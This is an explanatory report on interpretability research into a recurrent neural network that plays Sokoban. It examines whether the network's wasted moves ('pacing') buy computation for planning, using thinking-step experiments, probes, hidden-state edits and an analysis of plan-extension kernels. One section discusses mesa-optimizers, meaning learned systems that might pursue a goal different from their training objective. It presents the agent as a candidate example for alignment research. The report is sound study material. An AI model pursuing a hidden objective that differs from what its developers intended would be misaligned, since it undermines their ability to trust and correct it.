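# Pacing, stalling and time allocation as evidence of planning in trained agents

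## The Sokoban agent and the idea of buying time

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives rewards or penalties, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. Some trained agents make moves that bring them no closer to their goal. One explanation is pacing, in which the agent uses these moves to gain time to compute before it does something it cannot undo. Researchers have studied this idea most closely in a small neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

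In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) describe a level with four boxes, A to D, and four targets, a to d. The agent first walks down to a square labelled y, up to target c, down to a square labelled z, back up to y and then to z again, without touching a box. It then pushes A onto a, moves B and C into position, and pushes B, C and D onto their targets, solving the level without a mistake. The researchers reran the level, but fed the network the starting image for six extra steps before letting the agent move. This time the agent went straight to box A and then played the same solution.

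So the walk didn't help solve the puzzle, each step of it slightly reduced the agent's reward, and the agent didn't need it after standing still for six steps. But this is one level, which the authors picked as an illustration from the first ten levels that the agent solved faster after the extra steps, so it can suggest an explanation but can't establish one. Beside it they print another level on which the same six steps led the agent to take a longer route than before.

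### The game, the levels and the rewards

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid of walls and floor squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but if a wall or another box is in the way, neither the box nor the player moves. The player wins once every box is on a target.

Most of Sokoban's difficulty comes from the fact that boxes can't be pulled. *PACE* (2026), a paper on the timing of decisions in long tasks, gives the standard example of a box pushed into a corner. The box can never be moved out, so the level is lost unless the corner is a target. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the player can undo any mistake. Sokoban's traps are often less obvious than a corner. In another of the levels that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe, the agent pushes box C one square to the right and goes back to box A, but by then it can no longer get box B to its target. It goes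 on to place C and D and then mostly stands still. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as they grow.

Walking is always reversible, so an agent that wanders for five moves loses only those moves. Pushing the wrong box can make the level unsolvable, which is why extra computation is most valuable before a push.

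The levels come from a public collection called Boxoban. Each is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets, and the outer squares are always walls, which leaves a playable area of 8 by 8. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) produced the collection in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, with three grades of difficulty. The unfiltered levels come straight from a random generator. For the medium levels, they trained a small network on the task, wiped its memory at every time step, and kept only the levels it failed in ten attempts. For the hard levels, they did the same with a larger network that kept its memory. The medium set, which includes the level in the opening episode, therefore contains only levels that a network failed when it could not carry computation from one step to the next. This makes the set a good place to look for the benefits of carrying computation over, but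 results on it probably overstate those benefits.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organization FAR.AI trained their agent on 900,000 unfiltered levels and tested it on all three grades. Without extra thinking, it solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels, 76.6% of the medium ones and 42.8% of the hard ones.

Their reward scheme is simple. The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gets 10 for finishing the level. Every move costs 0.1, whatever it achieves; this is the step penalty. An agent that solves a level in thirty moves, which is the median solution length on the training levels, therefore collects 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. (Guez and colleagues state a penalty of only 0.01 in the original paper, a difference that bears on how cheap it is to dawdle.)

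The learning algorithm does not maximize this plain sum. It maximizes the expected return, in which later rewards count for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward for the present step, R₁ the reward for the next, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, which both research groups set to 0.97. A reward of 10 points thirty steps into the episode is worth 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4 points, at the start. A wasted move lowers the agent's total discounted reward because it incurs the penalty and delays every later reward by one step.

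### The network

Guez and colleagues designed the network to find out whether something like planning could arise without anybody building it in. Their Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, has no built-in model of the game's rules and no explicit procedure for looking ahead, both of which planning programs usually have. It is a recurrent network, so it carries an internal state from one time step to the next, and it learned how to use that state entirely from the rewards. The version discussed here, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers, which run three times for every move. FAR.AI trained its own copy for two billion moves and then released it. That copy has 1.29 million parameters, very few by current standards.

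One time step goes like this:

1. The network receives a picture of the board with one colored pixel per square. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position, turn the picture into an encoded observation.
2. Three recurrent layers process the encoded observation in turn. Their memory has the layout of the board: for every square, each layer holds a set of numbers about that square. These numbers are the hidden state. One pass through the three layers is a tick.
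3. The same three layers run twice more with the same weights and the same encoded observation, each time starting from the hidden state that the previous tick left behind.
4. A small final network reads the last layer and puts out a probability for each of the four moves, along with an estimate of the return still to come. The agent moves, and the hidden state stays in memory for the next step.

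If i stands for the encoded observation, s for the hidden state and f for one tick, the whole step is

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

Three ticks of three layers give the network nine sequential layers of computation per move, which can be too few. The filters in the recurrent layers cover only three by three squares, so most information travels to neighboring squares with each pass, although a pooling shortcut carries a coarse summary of the whole board faster. When Taufeeque and colleagues later analyzed FAR.AI's network, they found that it extends a box's intended route along a straight line one square at a time. A long route with several turns, or two conflicting routes, can easily take more passes than a single move allows.

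### How a useless move buys computation

The architecture forces a move after every third tick, whether or not the network has computed anything useful by then. Suppose the agent steps left into an empty square. The next picture is almost identical to the last one, because the walls, boxes and targets haven't moved. The hidden state also retains whatever the network worked out about the boxes in the first three ticks, so the network now runs three more ticks on nearly the same problem. If the agent then steps back to the right, the board is exactly as it was at the start, but the network has run six ticks instead of three and is about to run another three. The two moves lose the agent 0.2 points and slightly delay every later reward.

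*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) gives some independent evidence that Sokoban agents continue computation from one move to the next. It compares agents that divide a fixed amount of computation in different ways. An agent with four layers starts out with more complete plans than an agent with two, but the two-layer agent catches up over the next few moves. Among agents without recurrence, deeper ones did better, presumably because they had to do all their computation within one step.

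A network without memory gains nothing by waiting. For comparison with the DRC, FAR.AI trained a ResNet with more than twice as many parameters, which computes each move from the current picture alone. If it steps left and then right again, it receives the same picture and repeats the same calculation, so only chance in the choice of move can lead it anywhere new. Guez and colleagues noted that deep feedforward networks in general cannot store the intermediate steps of a calculation between moves. The ResNet does seem to form a plan of sorts. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear model, to predict the future directions of the boxes from the ResNet's activations, and it reached an F1 score of 84.5% (F1 combines the share of correct predictions with the share of true cases found; 100% is perfect). But the plan did not improve during the episode, because the network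 rebuilds it from scratch at every move. So if a ResNet walks in circles, a need for more ticks cannot be the reason.

Extra ticks can reach the DRC by several routes, and the literature's vocabulary for them is not consistent.

| | Who causes it | What the network receives | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking step | the experimenter | the same observation again | none |
| NOOP | the agent | the same observation again | 0.1 |
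| Cycle | the agent | changing observations, then the first one again | 0.1 per move |

In a thinking step, the experimenter runs the network on an unchanged picture and discards the move it outputs. Six thinking steps amount to eighteen ticks, all before the first real move. Guez and colleagues called their version of this a forced "no-op". In this report, a NOOP is an action that the agent itself selects and that changes nothing. FAR.AI's agent has no wait action, only the four directions, though walking into a wall has the same effect. A cycle is a run of moves that returns the whole board, including the boxes and player, to an earlier state. Anyone can find cycles in a game log without a theory about the network, but calling them pacing assumes that the agent gains computation from them.

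It is a little odd that the agent in the opening episode walked instead of pushing against a wall, which would have given it the same number of extra time steps for the same penalty and left the image unchanged. The rewards don't favor either action, so the agent may have walked because of an accident of training.

### Plans, search and mesa-optimizers

People who say that an agent "thinks ahead" often conflate two claims about what the extra ticks do. The weaker claim is that the network has a plan, meaning that it represents a sequence of future actions. Taufeeque and colleagues found such representations in the DRC, in a form that a person can read directly. Certain channels of the hidden state each stand for a direction, and a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square in that direction. If the agent is going to push a box down twice and then right twice,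 a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two.

The stronger claim is that the network searches, meaning it generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and picks the best. A network could plan without searching, by extending a single draft with every tick, and it would still do better with more time. Taufeeque and colleagues describe something in between. Fragments of routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a fragment runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative emerge. When two fragments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. They call this bidirectional planning with a form of backtracking. Whether it is search in the strict sense depends on whether suppressing a weaker fragment counts as evaluating a candidate.

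Alignment researchers care about the answer because of a worry set out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense, and it may produce a network that is one too, called a mesa-optimizer. Nobody wrote down the network's objective, which may differ from the one used in training, so the network could competently pursue the wrong goal. For years there were few concrete examples. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about work at FAR.AI in early 2023, explains that the research leading to the Sokoban agent began as a search for them. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and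 colleagues, 2024), which presented the agent, described it as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically. The later slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* go further and call it a "Concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". But Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so behavior alone cannot show that a system is one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without optimizing for anything. By that definition, the agent's walking in circles is a reason to examine the network's internals, but it doesn't establish that the network is an optimizer.

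### The inference to be tested

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues propose that the agent delays because its plan is unfinished. If they are right, the network must lack a workable plan when the episode starts and must use the ticks it gains during the walk to complete one. The walk must also disappear when the network gets a plan some other way. The opening episode is consistent with this last condition, and so are the totals over many levels, where six thinking steps remove about three quarters of the cycles that begin in the first five moves.

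The word "because" is compatible with two different mechanisms. The network might contain a signal that its plan is incomplete, and that signal might trigger the walking. Or the network might wander whenever no move stands out, and training might have kept this behavior because it happened to increase reward. The second mechanism would produce the same walk from y to c to z without any internal signal that the plan is incomplete.

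## What extra computation does for the agent

Both mechanisms depend on extra ticks improving the agent's play. If three more ticks never led to a better move, training would not favor a habit that loses the agent 0.1 points per step. The direct test is to give the agent extra ticks without the penalty and count how many more levels it solves.

### Free thinking steps

Guez and colleagues ran this test in the paper that introduced the DRC. At the start of each episode, they replaced the agent's chosen moves with up to ten that had no effect, which gave the network more computation but no new information. Across five networks tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, the share of levels solved rose by about five percentage points. Training had included no such steps, so the benefit was a by-product of learning to play.

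A simpler recurrent network, a fully connected LSTM, did not improve from waiting. It also carries a hidden state from step to step, so memory alone doesn't guarantee that waiting helps. The network must also have learned a computation that makes progress when it runs again on the same picture. But the LSTM was a much weaker player, and even a larger version solved only 74% of the unfiltered levels, against 99% for the DRC. It may therefore have had no plan worth refining.

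Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test with FAR.AI's network on all 50,000 levels of the medium validation set, giving it between 0 and 16 thinking steps. The share solved rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to a peak of 81.3% with six. (Taufeeque and colleagues later report the same 4.7-point gain at ten steps, but the original paper reports it at six.) The gain amounts to more than 2,300 levels, far more than sampling error could produce on a set of that size.

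The net figure hides a good deal of movement in both directions:

| Outcome with six thinking steps | Share of all medium levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, unsolved without them | 6.87% |
| Unsolved, solved without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a better return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a worse return | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.50% |

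These are shares of all levels, so the share of failed levels that the agent solved with thinking time is higher. Without thinking time, the agent failed 23.4% of levels. With six thinking steps, it solved about three in ten of those, and failed about three in a hundred of the levels it could already solve. If repeating the same picture six times only disturbed the hidden state, the agent should have lost at least as many levels as it gained, and found longer solutions at least as often as shorter ones. Instead, gains outnumbered losses by three to one, and better returns outnumbered worse ones by more than three to one.

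On half of the levels, the extra computation didn't change the agent's reward, and on some it did harm. In one level, the agent took a longer route after thinking because it pushed box B onto its target first and then had to walk all the way back for box A.

Too much thinking can also be worse than none. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested the agent with up to 128 thinking steps on puzzles from public collections, many of them larger than its training boards. The gains were mostly small, and the best number of steps varied between collections. In a collection made for children, two steps raised the share solved from 86.9% to 93.4%, a difference of four levels out of 61. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers report the best result over several numbers of steps. One difficult level needed the full 128 steps. The agent solved another with anything from 0 to 16 steps but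 failed with 32 or more. During training, the network receives an unchanged picture only when the agent pushes against something that won't move, so it has probably had little training on long runs of identical pictures, and its hidden state may drift.

### Where the extra time helps

If the network uses thinking steps to work out solutions, it should need more of them on levels with longer solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured each level's difficulty by solving it with A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the most promising partial solution and finds a shortest solution. They counted the moves in that solution and the positions A* expanded before finding it. They then sorted the levels by the fewest thinking steps the agent needed to solve them.

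Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average. The link to the number of positions A* expanded was much weaker and noisy. The researchers suspect that the DRC and A* rely on different heuristics. Their version of A* scored a position by how far each box was from its nearest target, so it expands unnecessary positions where that estimate is misleading, and the DRC may not have trouble in the same places. The length of the shortest solution doesn't depend on any heuristic. The pattern would also fit a network that builds its routes one square at a time, since a long route would then take many ticks even with few dead ends around it.

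Repeated attempts could also produce this trend. Each additional setting gives the agent another attempt, so the levels it first solves with 12 or 16 steps are ones it has already failed several times, and such levels tend to be hard even if the final success was luck. FAR.AI also trained a smaller network, DRC(1,1), which has one recurrent layer and makes one tick per move. It too solved more levels with thinking steps, but the levels it needed more steps for did not have longer solutions, so repeated attempts alone don't seem to produce the trend.

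Extra thinking time also changes the agent's behavior. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspected that, without it, the agent sometimes immediately carries out a greedy solution for a few of the boxes, which leaves boxes on the wrong targets and ruins the level. This fits the level described earlier, which the agent ruined by pushing box C too soon. With six thinking steps, it pushes box A onto its target first and solves the level.

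To test the idea more widely, they recorded when the first, second, third and fourth box reached a target. On average across all levels, thinking steps made every box arrive sooner. On the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, the first three boxes arrived later than they did without those steps, and the fourth arrived sooner. So on these levels the agent stops taking early points and spends more moves on preparation, which lets it finish.

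The result for the first three boxes is more reliable than the result for the fourth. An unsolved level never has all four boxes on targets at once, so in runs without thinking, a time for the fourth box can presumably come only from the small, unusual group of levels where the agent had pushed an earlier box back off its target.

The researchers point out that haste isn't necessarily a defect in the agent. Because every step carries a penalty, the agent might earn more on average by solving most levels quickly and failing a few than by taking care on every level.

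### The effect during training

The benefit of thinking steps appears early in training. FAR.AI saved copies of the network during training and compared the share of levels each solved with eight thinking steps and with none. By 70 million environment steps, about 3.5% of the run, the difference on medium levels was already large. After that, the difference kept growing on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

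Thinking steps may have become less useful on medium levels partly because the network had fewer failures left to repair. It failed more than half of these levels after 100 million steps of training, but fewer than a quarter by the end. On hard levels, the finished network still fails more often than it succeeds. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the decline, which are that the network's heuristics improve until many levels need little thought, and that the agent learns to take the time it needs through its own moves. If the second reason is right, an agent without free steps already gets some extra computation, and the 4.7 points understate how much extra computation helps it.

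### Reading the plan

A higher solve rate doesn't show what the network does with its ticks. For instance, the network might only be extracting better features from the picture. To find out, several researchers have tried to decode the agent's plans from its hidden state.

The most informative tool is a box-direction probe, which predicts for each square of the board whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction. The researchers let the agent play, record its activations, label each square afterwards with what happened, and fit the probe to those labels. If the probe succeeds on new levels, the network's activations contain information about pushes that are still many moves away. The probe reaches an F1 score of about 84% on FAR.AI's DRC(3,3). Garriga-Alonso and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of the probe's training data because they expected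 the network to still be forming its strategy then.

Box directions are only part of a plan, because they omit the order in which the agent will push the boxes and the route it will walk between them. The researchers trained separate probes for such features but concentrated on box directions because these had the strongest influence on behavior.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Garriga-Alonso and colleagues edited the hidden state to represent a different box direction and checked whether the agent changed its move accordingly. The edits succeeded 49.3% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time under a looser measure that counts a success if the edit can steer the agent to any of the alternative moves. These results suggest that the representation influences the agent's moves strongly, but far from completely. Edits using a similar probe for the agent's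 own walking directions succeeded only 20.7% of the time, even by the looser measure. That makes sense if the network first decides where the boxes should go and then fits the walking around them.

In one nearly empty level, the researchers used such edits to lead the agent along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped editing, the agent switched to a shorter one. So the network doesn't write a route into its hidden state once and then follow it.

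In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test on a DRC(3,3) they had trained themselves. Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for a single square, and adding the neighboring squares hardly helped. Probes given the raw board instead of the hidden state did far worse, so the hidden-state probes weren't computing the solution themselves.

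The team then built levels with a short route and a long route to the solution. In some levels the agent walked these routes, and in others it pushed a box along them. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers edited the hidden state by adding the pattern that their probe associated with "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels, while edits using random patterns of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The random figure for walking levels is high and varied enormously between runs, so the box levels provide stronger evidence.

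A probe that decodes the agent's plan can show how the plan changes during thinking steps. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. The decoded plan increasingly matched what the agent later did, as measured by macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the possible answers so that a probe can't score well just by answering "never" on every square. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also measured the plan's growth in a different way. They followed the chains of decoded arrows that start at the boxes and counted the squares that carried an arrow, and both the chains and the count grew over the thinking steps. The one-layer DRC(1,1) showed the same growth, although its plans were reliable mainly for the near future.

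The probe's score measures whether the agent will do what its hidden state indicates, so the score could rise even if the agent were only becoming more committed to a bad plan. The solve rate also rises, which rules this out as the main explanation.

Bush and colleagues also compared how the plan representation and the benefit of extra thinking time developed over training. They saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well the probes could read plans and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when forced to stand still for five steps first. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the benefit appeared reliably only once the plan representation was fairly well formed. Many things improve together early in training, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence, but it is stronger when combined with the edits,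 which show that the agent acts on these representations.

### How a tick lengthens a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues explain why more ticks should produce longer plans. They inspected all 96 channels in the recurrent layers of FAR.AI's network by hand, without using probes. They classed 59 as path channels, which represent future moves of boxes or of the agent. The other 37 mostly mark targets, represent the next move, or have no meaning the researchers could identify.

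Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel can store the later push until the agent has completed the earlier one, and the later push then moves to a short-term channel.

To test how much the agent relies on what these channels accumulate, the researchers erased the stored values and let the network recompute them from the previous observation alone. This is close to the opposite of adding a thinking step, because it removes computation carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the benefit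 of carrying the hidden state forward therefore comes from the path channels, which hold the agent's plan.

The plan grows through what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels. A kernel here is a block of weights, three squares by three, through which the values in one channel affect another channel, or the same one, at the next pass. Growth works roughly like this:

1. The encoded picture raises the values in the path channels beside boxes and targets, which gives each route a first square at either end.
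2. A kernel in, say, a "right" channel takes a high value at one square and raises the value at the next square along. Forward and backward growth have separate kernels.
3. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which produces a turn. Because they are weaker, a route normally turns only when it can't continue straight.
4. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values that stop the route from running through them.

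A route advances one square per pass through a layer, but the network's three layers have many similar channels, and this redundancy lets the route cover several squares within a single move. In one 20 by 20 level, the pieces of the plan reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

The network also needs extra passes to choose between conflicting routes. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a box with two equally good routes to its target, down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appear in the hidden state during the agent's first time step. The slightly stronger one suppresses the other only in the second step, so the network must choose its first move before it has settled on a route. When the researchers deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, the suppression stopped and both routes stayed active.

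Correcting a mistake takes longer still, because the negative values from an obstacle have to travel back along the route. In a test of this mechanism on 512 levels, flipping the negative values to positive in long-term channels kept the network from erasing the neighboring part of the route in 85.1% of cases. Doing the same in short-term channels worked in only 48.9% of cases, probably because negative values there also serve other purposes, such as suppressing competing routes.

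More ticks can't extend a plan indefinitely, because the values fade as a route gets longer. On a 40 by 40 board, the plan could not get past about 10 to 15 squares. The network solved zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2, without further training, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Few routes on an ordinary board are long enough for fading to matter much, so fading probably isn't the main reason the benefit peaks at six thinking steps. By then, many plans may already be as good as the network can make them.

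Extension kernels also appeared in four more independently trained networks, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. In the original network, the pattern of connections that lets one direction suppress another was complete after 19 million training steps, well before 70 million, by which point thinking steps clearly help.

### A plan in a single pass

The ResNet, which has no memory, shows that a network can form a long plan without extra time. A probe on its activations predicts box moves with about 80% accuracy even 50 steps ahead. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained the same probe on one layer at a time, its F1 score rose over the first four layers, reaching 63.9%, so the ResNet seems to refine its plan from layer to layer within one pass. The probe that reads all layers together does much better, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan.

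The fully trained DRC solves 42.8% of the hard levels, while the ResNet solves only 26.2%. The DRC is also better on easy levels, and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that this accounts for the difference. When they compared versions of the two networks that did equally well on the unfiltered levels, those versions did about equally well on the harder ones too. Memory lets the DRC benefit from waiting and may well help it learn the game, but it doesn't give the DRC a separate advantage on hard levels.

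### Evidence for and against search

This evidence supports the claim that the network has a plan and that extra ticks improve it. It is less clear whether the network searches in the strict sense. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found no explicit search, but they hold that conclusion with low confidence. They looked for the values that a searching network might assign to candidate plans. They trained probes to read the network's estimate of its future return from individual squares, then checked the readings by eye and found no correspondence to different plans. A probe that read the whole board predicted the estimate almost perfectly, but it was probably just counting the squares the agent would step on, which nearly determines the return. However, these probes targeted the network's overall estimate and could easily have missed a value attached to a rejected route.

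By contrast, Bush and colleagues find a strong resemblance to parallelized bidirectional search, which extends many routes at once from both ends. Their best evidence comes from a set of levels where an obvious route doesn't work. In one, the shortest route for a box runs down a corridor, but a box there would block the agent from reaching the place it has to push from. The first decoded plan uses the corridor, but over the following ticks a longer, workable route replaces it. The researchers take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. However, they designed these levels by hand to make the process visible, and the change doesn't reveal whether the network predicted the blockage or a local conflict between channels erased the first route.

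Taufeeque and colleagues also call the algorithm bidirectional search, and they match parts of the network to the usual parts of a search program, including a partial model of how moves change the board and something like a value for each move. The papers' different conclusions depend largely on whether suppressing a weaker route counts as evaluating it. They don't come from rival research groups, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three papers.

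Taufeeque and colleagues set the network's hidden state by hand so that it contained two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When they left the long route three squares short and the short route two, the network chose the short one. The network therefore chooses between candidate routes according to how soon and how strongly each one connects, and it usually chooses short routes because it finishes them first. This is much cruder than working out which plan would earn more reward.

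This crudeness occasionally affects play. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found a training level in which the agent tries to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes one on, pushes it off to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely. They report that such cases are rare and that the network usually handles dependencies between boxes correctly. But a system that compared whole plans by their outcomes should have rejected this plan, because it can never finish the level.

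## The agent's own wasted moves

The agent solves more levels when an experimenter holds it still for a few steps. Guez and colleagues first ran this test, but because they imposed the waiting, their result doesn't show whether an agent would ever stall on its own. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), one version of FAR.AI's study of its Sokoban agent, addresses this question with a series of tests on the agent's wasted moves.

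### What counts as a cycle

A cycle returns the whole board to an earlier state, so it makes no progress on the puzzle. Because Sokoban is deterministic, if you cut a cycle out of a solution, the remaining moves still solve the level, and in fewer steps.

The definition misses other kinds of wasted moves. An agent may waste ten moves by wandering to the far side of the board and starting on a box there, but if it never returns to an earlier state, the log will contain no cycle.

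Cycles also tend to overlap. If the agent steps left, right, left and right, it returns to its starting position after two moves and again after four, and to the square on the left after three. Taufeeque and colleagues merged all overlapping cycles, so this counts as one. In the opening episode, the agent's returns to square y and then to square z also overlap, so they count as a single cycle too.

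After merging, the researchers had 13,702 cycles on the medium validation levels. If they ran all 50,000 levels in that set, as FAR.AI did to measure the benefit of thinking steps, the agent makes about one cycle for every 3.6 levels, and at least 72% of levels contain none. Any pacing would then occur on a minority of levels. The ResNet, which carries nothing over from one move to the next, almost never goes in cycles.

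### When the cycles happen

Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the cycles start in the first five steps of the episode. If cycles were equally likely at any point in a typical thirty-move solution, only about a sixth would start that early.

The pacing hypothesis predicts this pattern because, at the start, the network has had the fewest ticks to form a plan and the agent still has every box to push. But the first few moves differ from later ones in other ways (the hidden state starts blank, for instance), so the timing is only weak evidence for pacing.

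### Free time at the start of the level

A stronger test is to give the network extra thinking steps before its first move and see whether the cycles go away. The researchers ran the medium levels with different numbers of thinking steps and, for each number, counted the cycles that the agent made in its first five steps across all episodes. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of them.

Three quarters of the cycles disappeared when the network was given thinking steps, even though the levels, the network's weights and the agent's starting position in each level were the same in every run. If the layout of a level made the agent walk in circles however much computation the network had done, those cycles should have remained.

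The remaining quarter may occur because six steps are too few on some levels, or because some cycles have nothing to do with planning. The 75% could also overestimate the share of cycles that thinking steps prevent, because the count covers only the first five steps. A cycle that the agent postponed until its eighth move would count as prevented.

FAR.AI found a similar effect in its smaller network, DRC(1,1). It makes most of its cycles at the start of a level, and more than 60% of them disappear with extra thinking steps. The behavior is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one set of trained weights. The result also shows that the cycles can stop without a very good plan, because the smaller network's plans remain considerably worse, with a probe score of about 60% against 84% for the larger network.

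### Standing still in place of a cycle

The next test deals with cycles wherever they occur in an episode, and it matches the amount of free time to the length of each one:

1. The agent plays a level normally, and the researchers record where each cycle starts and how many moves, N, it takes.
2. They run the level again up to the point where the cycle would start.
3. They hold the agent still for N thinking steps, which give the network as many ticks as the cycle would have.
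4. They let the agent continue, and compare its moves with those it made after the cycle in the original run.

If the agent walks in circles only to gain ticks, the two runs should continue in the same way. In at least 60% of cases, they did so for at least 30 steps, the length of a typical solution.

This standard is strict in that two runs count as different if the agent goes right and then down in one, and down and then right in the other, even though the order doesn't matter. But the figure also overstates the support for the hypothesis, because the agent often plays the same way whatever the experimenter does. On half of the medium levels, six thinking steps at the start did not change its reward. Some of the agreement would probably have occurred even if walking and standing still had different effects on the network.

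Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether the agent made a cycle after standing still. In 82.4% of cases, it made no new cycle within the next N steps. If the thinking steps had done nothing, the agent would have made the cycle it was about to make, and this figure would have been close to zero.

After a real cycle, though, the figure is 98.8%. At face value, the agent is about fifteen times as likely to cycle after standing still as after walking a cycle (17.6% against 1.2%), so thinking steps replace most cycles but not all. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers merged overlapping cycles. A second loop that overlaps a real cycle is counted as part of it, but after thinking steps there is no earlier loop to merge with.

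The check is also very short. For a cycle of two moves, it covers only the next two steps, so an agent that stood still twice, took two useful steps and then walked in a circle would count as a success.

FAR.AI's blog post about the research makes a stronger claim than the paper does. In the post, Taufeeque and colleagues write that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared" when the network had to think first, and that this "confirms that the network uses these cycles to formulate a plan". In the paper, they say that thinking steps "largely remove" the network's perceived need for cycles and that the evidence suggests a strategy of gaining time, but that they can't rule out heuristics that work over several steps.

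The paper's wording is closer to what the experiment found. A cycle that doesn't occur in the next N steps may still occur later, and the 82.39% figure doesn't come from measuring a plan. The abstract is less careful, stating as a finding that the network "learns to give itself extra computation steps" by pacing.

### The plan during a cycle

In the substitution tests, the agent usually stops cycling once the network has had more ticks. If pacing explains the cycles, the plan must also be poor when a cycle begins and improve while the agent walks. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues measured the F1 score of the box-direction probe's predictions.

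To see how the score works, suppose that the agent will push boxes off ten squares before the episode ends, and that the probe marks eight squares, six of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its marks that are correct, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the real pushes that it found, is 6/10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

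In the example, the harmonic mean is about 67%. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a probe can't score well by marking every square or only the one where a push is most obvious. The probe stays fixed in this test, so its score can be used to grade the plan.

For comparison, the researchers used steps at the same points in the episode from levels where the agent was not in a cycle at that moment.

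| | In a cycle | At matched steps outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start, hard levels | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Average change per step, hard levels | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
| Average change per step, medium levels | +1.40 points | +0.84 points |

The agent's plans are much worse when it is about to walk in a circle, by 17 points on the hard levels. The hypothesis predicts this, but the steps before a circle and the steps they are compared with come from different levels. The agent probably walks in circles on harder or more confusing levels, where its plans may be poor throughout. A confusing level could cause both bad plans and aimless walking, without the bad plans causing the walking.

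The plans also improve during the cycles. When the agent walks in a circle without touching a box, it has the same pushes left to make at the end as at the start. The correct answers for the probe stay the same, so a higher score has to come from a change in the hidden state. Outside cycles, the agent makes some of those pushes, which changes what the probe has to predict.

The difference in speed is less impressive because the researchers matched the steps by time, not by the quality of the plan, and a poor plan has more room to improve. On the hard levels, a plan at the start of a cycle is 48.9 points short of a perfect score and gains 0.96 points per step, or 2.0% of the gap. A plan outside a cycle is 31.9 points short and gains 0.60, or 1.9%. By this rough calculation, both kinds of step close the gap at almost the same rate. If the highest achievable score is nearer to the 84% that the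 probe usually achieves, the plans in cycles close their gap a little more slowly.

This doesn't count against pacing, since a step gives the network three ticks whether it goes in a circle or in a useful direction. But it does mean the faster improvement isn't evidence that the network does anything special while the agent walks in circles. A better comparison would pair each cycle with a moment outside a cycle when the agent's plan was equally poor.

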